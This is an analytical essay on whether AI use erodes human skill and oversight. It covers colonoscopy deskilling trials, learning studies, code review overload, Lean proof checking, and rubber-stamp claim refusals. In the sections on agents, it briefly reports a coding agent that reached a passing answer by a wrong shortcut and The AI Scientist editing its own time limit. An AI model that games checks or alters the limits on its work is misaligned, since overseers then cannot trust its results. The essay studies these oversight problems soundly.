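Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others, at random. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done without AI in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, while doctors got used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

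| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

With the AI off, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of the earlier rate. At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.009), but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be fairly small. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

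The doctors probably missed mostly small adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards.

### What else changed that winter

The study had no control group of similar clinics that didn't use AI during the same months. This matters because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

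Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. This would have helped show whether doctors hurried. Patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and the researchers adjusted only for whether a patient was over or under 60. But the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this should have raised the detection rate.

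The results with the AI on also suggest that something else changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device increased detection by about 20%. If nothing else had changed, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients on AI days, but they found them in 25.3%. A rate of 25.3% with AI corresponds to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% they achieved on days without AI. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, and so would a decline in the doctors' own searching that affected both kinds of day.

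Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose skills had already declined from using AI. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The doctors also had little opportunity to get out of practice, since they did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. A skill built over decades seems unlikely to fade in three months of such regular practice. If the AI did cause the fall, it more probably changed how hard or how carefully the doctors looked.

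The two clinics with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. In *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a UCSF CODEX commentary, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers declined the most. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a clinic's rate will tend to drop back anyway after an unusually good few months. About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. It is hard to see why AI would harm women's skills so much more than men's, so regression to the mean may explain this difference too.

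The schedule, rather than the doctors, determined who was examined without AI, so selection bias is a smaller problem. However, Zhou notes that the paper leaves unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were in the randomised group.

### Whether doctors lost skill or moved their attention

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that AI led to "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool reliably does for them and turn to other parts of the task, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at other parts of the task.

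In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's markers instead of searching systematically. AI could plausibly reduce effort this way, but the study measured what doctors do with the AI on, so it doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is off.

Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating", which is a fair description, and that the field needed rigorous trials to establish whether the effect was real.

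### Later studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre, with AI installed in half the examination rooms. The study matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was installed continued to improve, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

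An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. That is too strong, because the doctors worked both with and without AI, so there was no comparison group that never used it. Over three years, practice could have improved their skills while AI slowed the improvement, and the study would still have found no decline. The editorial acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system.

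In the same data, Henry and East noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors from dangerous polyps by drawing their attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a better explanation. They may well be right, but that would mean the matching didn't make the groups equal, which also weakens the study's reassuring conclusion.

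Henry and East also explain that the adenoma detection rate is a less useful measure of skill while AI is on, because software that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making anyone's inspection more thorough.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) gave endoscopists AI and then removed it. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They used this measure in place of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require laboratory results.

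| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate, but the study could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to about 23%, a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors began their last phase about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

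The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities chosen at random to receive AI devices with 97 that hadn't yet received them, using about 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. In Poland, by contrast, the overall rate fell from 28.4% before AI arrived to 24.0% afterwards, counting colonoscopies with and without it.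 The American result makes it harder to believe that AI caused that whole decline, because this would mean that adopting AI made the Polish clinics worse even though doctors had its help about half the time.

But the American study doesn't show how well doctors perform without AI. The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used it, and they say its effect on skill "remains undetermined". GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 of the endoscopists. About three-quarters said they used the tool in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

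*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. The evidence that AI has eroded endoscopists' skill is therefore weak, though the evidence against this is not much stronger.

### Having the tool and relying on it

All of these studies compare doctors before and after they get access to AI, but access doesn't determine how much a doctor relies on it. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors mostly searched for themselves and used the AI as a second check, learning to ignore its false alarms. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the AI.

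Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. But if Polish doctors are similar, endoscopists with almost 28 years of experience are unlikely to have become dependent on AI within three months. They couldn't avoid the AI as easily as the Canadians could, because their clinics switched it on according to a schedule. Distraction or irritation might therefore explain some of the poor results on days with AI, but not those on days without it. Barkun and colleagues recommend tracking how doctors use the AI over time, since heavy reliance could be an early sign of deskilling. A study that did this could also check whether the doctors who relied on AI most were the ones whose skills declined.

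### Three meanings of deskilling

People use "deskilling" to mean losing a skill, never acquiring it or trying less hard. All three can produce the same low score when the AI is off, and engineers' own reports of fading skills don't reliably distinguish them either. Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, someone who never had it needs teaching, and someone who is trying less hard needs a reason to try harder.

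| | Score before using AI | Likely result after some time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | High | Gradual recovery with practice |
| Never acquired the skill | Low, or no score at all | Little recovery without training |
| Tries less hard | High | Quick recovery, especially when the result matters |

The Polish doctors already had the skill, as did the airline pilots whose navigation got worse without a flight computer. To study people who never acquire a skill, researchers need to test beginners.

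### Programmers who never learned the library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with programmers learning Trio, a Python library that helps a program handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio. They built two features with it and then took a quiz. The software blog Engineer's Codex reports that half had an AI chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both features, while the other half had only web search and documentation.

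*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that people with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz than those without it, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. They finished in about 19.5 minutes on average, compared with 23 for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The quiz gap was largest on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People need this skill to check an AI's work, so those who delegate to an AI while learning may become less able to supervise it.

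None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they can't have lost any skill with it, and randomisation makes the comparison fair. The main limitation is that they had one short session and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI group would catch up after a few weeks of using the library.

Other trials suggest that AI's effect on skill depends heavily on how people use it. Fan reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable harm in the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a third, with 120 people,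 those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days. AI therefore doesn't always prevent learning, but good results while using it are not evidence that people have learned.

### People who stop trying

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied effort in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

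| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment also used a test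 beforehand, but found a significant difference in skipping.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to forget how to do fractions, so the results probably reflect effort more than lost skill. But effort may not explain everything. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the control group. The AI group may have tried less hard on those problems too, or the control group may have benefited from working through 11 practice problems on their own.

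In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use the AI. These differences don't show that asking for answers lowered scores. The people who didn't use the AI also did much better than the control group, which had no access to it. Leaving the AI unused can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more diligent to begin with.

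Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If it disappears overnight, it would matter little for someone who uses AI every day, except on days when the AI fails.

### How to test unaided performance properly

Fan defines the quantity to measure as the change, from a baseline to a later test, in what a person can do without AI. This includes how well they retain the skill and apply it to new problems. Each colonoscopy study had some of the features needed to measure this well, but none had all of them.

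Before the AI tool is adopted, evaluators should measure unaided performance for long enough that one unusually good or bad season doesn't distort the baseline. They should also record what affects the difficulty of the work, such as patients' ages and the reasons for their examinations. Evaluators should record effort too, and for endoscopists withdrawal time is a reasonable measure of it.

If people choose when to work without AI, they may choose the easy cases. Randomising the AI-off periods would prevent this. The Polish clinics avoided the problem by using a schedule, but they did about half their colonoscopies without AI, which kept the doctors in practice and could have preserved the skill that the study was meant to test. Fewer AI-off days would better show what happens to people who use AI almost all the time. If AI does improve detection, fewer patients would also miss out on that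 benefit.

**A control group that hasn't adopted the AI.** The effect of the AI is then the change in the group that adopted it minus the change in the control group:

**effect = (after − before, with AI adopted) − (after − before, control group)**

The "after" score for the first group comes only from its AI-off periods. Suppose scores at similar Polish clinics without AI had fallen by 4 points when screening stopped. The effect of AI would then have been −6 − (−4) = −2 points, a third of the apparent decline.

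By a standard calculation, a study would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. Adding an equally large control group roughly doubles the number needed per group and period, to about 1,640, or more than 6,500 in total. The true number is higher because results from patients of the same doctor aren't independent. Four clinics couldn't do that many in a few months, but the Veterans network does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. It has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will lose its control group. It could still randomise periods with the AI switched off.

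After the main test, there should be a recovery period in which some participants work without AI for several weeks while the evaluator keeps measuring their performance. A quick return to the baseline would suggest they had been trying less hard, while a slow one would suggest they were relearning a lost skill. The evaluator could also tell a random half of them that a session counts as a test. If those people do much better than the other half, the skill is still there.

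Beginners need a different comparison because they have no earlier skill from which to measure a decline. An editorial on the Veterans study, described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), warned that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until it is removed. To find those gaps, a training programme could randomly assign some trainees to learn without AI at first, then test everyone without it. The same design would work for programmers, but they have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. The evaluator would therefore have to write tests of equal difficulty, such as finding known errors in unfamiliar code.

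## Code and proofs produced faster than people can review them

People whose unaided skill is intact can still lose oversight of an AI system if it produces work they can't review. There may be too much of it, so that a developer who could judge any one of forty code changes has time for only ten. The work may be too complex, in which case extra time may not help a reviewer who lacks the background to follow it. Or it may arrive without a record of how it was made, so that even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to tell that a sensible-looking table of results rests on a faulty analysis. Hiring more reviewers helps only with the first of these problems.

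### The arithmetic of review capacity

The hours available set a ceiling on review coverage, the share of output that someone has properly examined:

**maximum review coverage = review hours available / (number of outputs × hours needed for each)**

If the result is above 100%, the reviewers have time to spare. Suppose a team has ten developers, and each day every developer proposes one change and spends 45 minutes reviewing colleagues' changes. That gives the team 7.5 hours of review time a day. A proper review takes 30 minutes at first.

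| Output per day | Review hours needed | Maximum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 changes | 5 | 100% |
| 20 changes | 10 | 75% |
| 20 changes, each 1.74 times as long | 17.4 | 43% |
| Eight times the original amount of code | 40 | 19% |

The growth in the table is realistic. The middle rows match what happened at a company described below. The last row matches Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code as of May.

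The table assumes that review time is proportional to length, which is only roughly true, because a long, repetitive change can be easier to check than a short, subtle one. Reviewing everything in the last row would take each developer four hours a day. Hiring more developers wouldn't increase the share of code that could be reviewed if each of them also used AI to produce eight times as much code.

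When the hours run out, the remaining work can wait in a queue, get a quicker reading or bypass human reviewers altogether.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

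AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Since these are shares of a growing total, it helps to convert them into numbers. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 by the end:

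| Human review | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without any human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

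These records measure review coverage only roughly, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment only on a spelling mistake. If coverage lay between the share of changes with comments and the share with any human review, it was between 39% and 89% at the start and between 21% and 68% at the end. The ranges overlap, so a fall isn't certain, but it seems very likely because each reviewer's load doubled and the changes got longer.

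The pull requests that people reviewed seem to have received reasonable attention. Those written with AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than comparable ones by the same author, and drew about 9% more comments. But thorough review became slower. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell in 2026, which He and colleagues attribute to work bypassing thorough human review rather than to faster reviewing.

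Code review has also become less detailed in open-source AI projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from the three quarters up to June 2026. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use received a human review in both periods. But in the later period, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines on these pull requests as in early 2024, and 36% as many on those with signs of AI use. Regular contributors were typically submitting almost three times as much code. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as they used to but spread them over far more code. Tracking only whether a human had reviewed each pull request would have missed this change.

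Reviewers can use AI to read faster. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results don't show that AI review solves the volume problem. Using AI also changes what people review, because someone who reads an AI's summary instead of the change itself can reject only the problems that the summary reveals.

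### What a flat revert rate can hide

If less human review had let more bad code through, developers should have had to undo more of it. They undo a change with a revert, which is itself a pull request. He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. This is reassuring only if people still notice faults as often as they used to, because the revert rate depends on three things:

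**revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults noticed × share of noticed faults undone by a revert**

Suppose that half of all noticed faults lead to a revert. Two very different situations then produce the same rate:

| Per 1,000 merged changes | Careful reading | Little reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 20 | 40 |
| Faults noticed | 10 (50%) | 10 (25%) |
| Reverts | 5 | 5 |
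| **Faults nobody has noticed** | **10** | **30** |

When fewer people read code, more faults can get in and fewer people can find them later. Developers may also revert faulty code less often when an AI agent can quickly write a patch instead. He and colleagues looked for this by checking how often developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other code, but they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check, too, can count only faults that somebody noticed. The researchers take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that counting reverts misses many defects and maintenance problems.

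The flat rate is equally consistent with AI reviewers catching what people used to catch. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. That would be a real improvement, since the checks in place at the time missed all of these bugs. But the analysis left out bugs that those checks caught, so it can't measure how many bugs a person would catch but the automated reviewer would miss, which is what matters most to a company that uses AI review to replace people rather than assist them.

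A company could tell the two explanations apart by paying experienced developers to thoroughly review a random sample of changes that nobody commented on. If they found many more faults than in a similar sample from before the surge, then faults had been going unnoticed while the revert rate stayed flat.

### Engineers who supervise agents at Anthropic

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check, which is sensible when review time is limited.

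Some described what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires coding skills that may fade through using Claude. One worried less about losing the skills themselves than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone without experience might have accepted. Others were relaxed, including one who admitted to getting rusty but expected the skills to come back if needed. Some did tasks by hand to stay sharp.

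These are people's impressions of their own skills, and trials that take the AI away are a better test of whether skills have declined. The answers also weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The study does show that engineers who knew the technology well had noticed the risk themselves.

In a separate study of Claude Code users, Anthropic found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers did, and that experts in a subject did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. The study counted a task as a success if it was accomplished, with evidence such as passing tests. Because a dangerous solution can also pass tests, these results are only weak evidence that supervision takes less skill than the engineers feared.

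Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that this estimate covers only the time needed to read the output; checking it would take longer.

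Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of them. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of work. The increase doesn't mean that people review more of the output, because a dashboard can show that fifty agents have finished but not whether the results are any good.

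The same summary reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. An agent that is waiting can't go further without that person, though a manager could see the wait as waste. Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. If a company assumes it is, the easiest way to reduce the waiting is to remove the points at which a person has a say.

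One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic has begun publishing figures on how well it oversees its agents' actions, but Bodkin and colleagues object that neither its figures nor OpenAI's show whether staff understand what the agents produce. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors at short notice and without using AI.

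This is appealing because auditors can check a sample of projects. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No AI company has tried this yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on what counts as understanding.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) watched researchers in a computational biology laboratory test coding agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin of error, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. When the researchers reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one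 fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

The researchers caught this through auditing, which means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. Auditing requires a record, but a record complete enough to avoid missing information can be too long to review easily. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

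Monitoring an agent while it works adds time pressure, so it helps to know what to look for. The lead researcher gave the example of software that labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. He first plots the left and right front legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. This check takes seconds and requires no log, but it can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, it will attach every label to the wrong video frame, but the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

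People can also steer an agent by giving it instructions and limits before it starts. Scientists in the laboratory disagreed about how detailed these should be. With brief instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method, and in one small test it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions left less room for a bad choice, but the scientists had to do much of the thinking in advance, and a supervisor worried that they would "smuggle" the solution into a task meant to test the agent. For ordinary users, steering replaces some of the work of reviewing with the work of writing instructions. That saves time only if they can reuse the instructions or write them faster than they could check the result.

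This fieldwork took place in one laboratory, so it can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. It does show that an expert may be unable to tell from a correct answer alone that the method was wrong.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can have a computer check proofs written in the formal language Lean, while biologists have no equivalent way to check their results. Suppose an AI company posts 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, one person would take about 15 years to check them all. If 300 of them came with proofs written in Lean, a computer could check those proofs.

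Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics and from results it has already checked. If a sign error breaks a step, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same rules however long the proof is or however difficult its ideas are. Nobody needs to know how the AI found the proof, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The biologists' fly averages, in contrast, were useful only if the agent had used the right method.

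The kernel can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one somebody meant to prove. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version and a faulty one can look much alike:

- **Correct:** for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* and *q* are prime *and* *p* + *q* = *n*.
- **Faulty:** for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *if* *p* and *q* are prime, *then* *p* + *q* = *n*.

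The faulty version is trivial to prove by choosing *p* = 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition is false, and logic treats an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Lean's conventions can cause similar surprises. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

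A person therefore still has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions added to the usual axioms, and confirm that they match the claim in the paper. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and interesting. For a theorem about familiar objects, checking the statement may mean reading a few lines instead of a hundred pages. Checking takes longer when the theorem depends on new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

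There would be no such shortcut for the other 400 manuscripts in the example. Reviewing them at a week each would take one specialist about eight years. If the company withdrew three of them over mistakes, that wouldn't indicate how many of the others contain errors, because, as with reverts, somebody has to find the error first.

### How much carries over to software

Software developers already rely on automatic checks, mostly tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test is much weaker than a proof because it covers only the cases someone thought of. The fruit-fly analysis in effect passed a test, but the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with a different set of flies.

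Developers can go further and prove that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to read the code to know that it meets the specification. But the specification can be wrong in the same way as a formal theorem. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

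That fixes the problem for sorting, but most software has no such tidy definition. A mathematician usually knows what a theorem should mean before anyone proves it, while a company often finds out what it wants from a product by building it and watching people use it. A complete specification of a large website could be as long as the code and would change every week. Proof is most useful where the requirements are short and stable, as in encryption, or where a new program only has to match the behaviour of a trusted older one.

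Some requirements are short even when the full specification would be too long to write out. One example is "Never delete the production database." A check that enforced this rule would have saved Grigorev's course platform without anyone having to understand the rest of the clean-up. Such checks can prevent particular disasters, but they can't establish that an agent's work is good.

An agent must not be able to change the automated checks on its work. Passi and Singh describe how The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An AI that writes a proof in Lean normally can't change the kernel that checks it, but a coding agent can often change both the program and its tests.

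Agents increasingly write the tests and specifications too, and these can also pile up faster than people read them. A company that wants to rely on machine checks instead of reading code should measure review coverage for the checks, which is the share that a person has examined closely enough to notice flaws such as a sorting specification that allows the program to return an empty list.

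## Insurance claims and benefit decisions: when a human signature is not a review

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A doctor who signs a refusal without reading the claim may therefore be breaking the law, whereas an engineer who approves code without reading it usually is not. The time the doctor spent on the claim can then become evidence in court.

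### Three hundred thousand refusals in a hundred hours

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each. When a bill arrives, software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

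Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000. Cigna already tracked how fast its medical directors cleared PxDx cases and sent them a monthly scorecard.

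The process was designed to need very little of the doctors' attention. They had probably not worn it out by clicking, as users of coding agents seem to. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it went on to do so. It had been paying every claim for the test without reading it, and estimated that PxDx would refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. A proper review would therefore have cost more than it saved, so the refusals made financial sense only if the doctor's part in them cost almost nothing.

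Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In its public defence, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already had the treatment, so a refusal affects payment, not care, and the doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a corrected code. Cigna (2023) said in a July statement that the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm in its formal answer to a lawsuit.

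Software that checks whether two codes match is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it is far from modern AI. The case is still useful here because a doctor can sign a lookup table's output unread just as easily as a language model's.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

An average review time puts a ceiling on how many files anyone can have read, even if nobody knows how the doctors divided their time:

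**maximum share of files reviewed = average time per file / shortest time a real review takes**

Suppose a real review takes at least two minutes. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors can have reviewed at most 1% of the claims, or about 3,000 of the 300,000, and then only if they spent no time on the others. If 30 seconds is enough for a review, the maximum is 4%.

The calculation depends on whether the clock recorded all the work and on what counts as a review. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a refusal. This description doesn't mention the patient's medical records, and if the doctor's task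 was to compare two codes, the software had already done it.

A long review time is weaker evidence than a short one, because a file can stay open while the doctor does something else. Review time also has to be judged against the task. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to verify each target independently.

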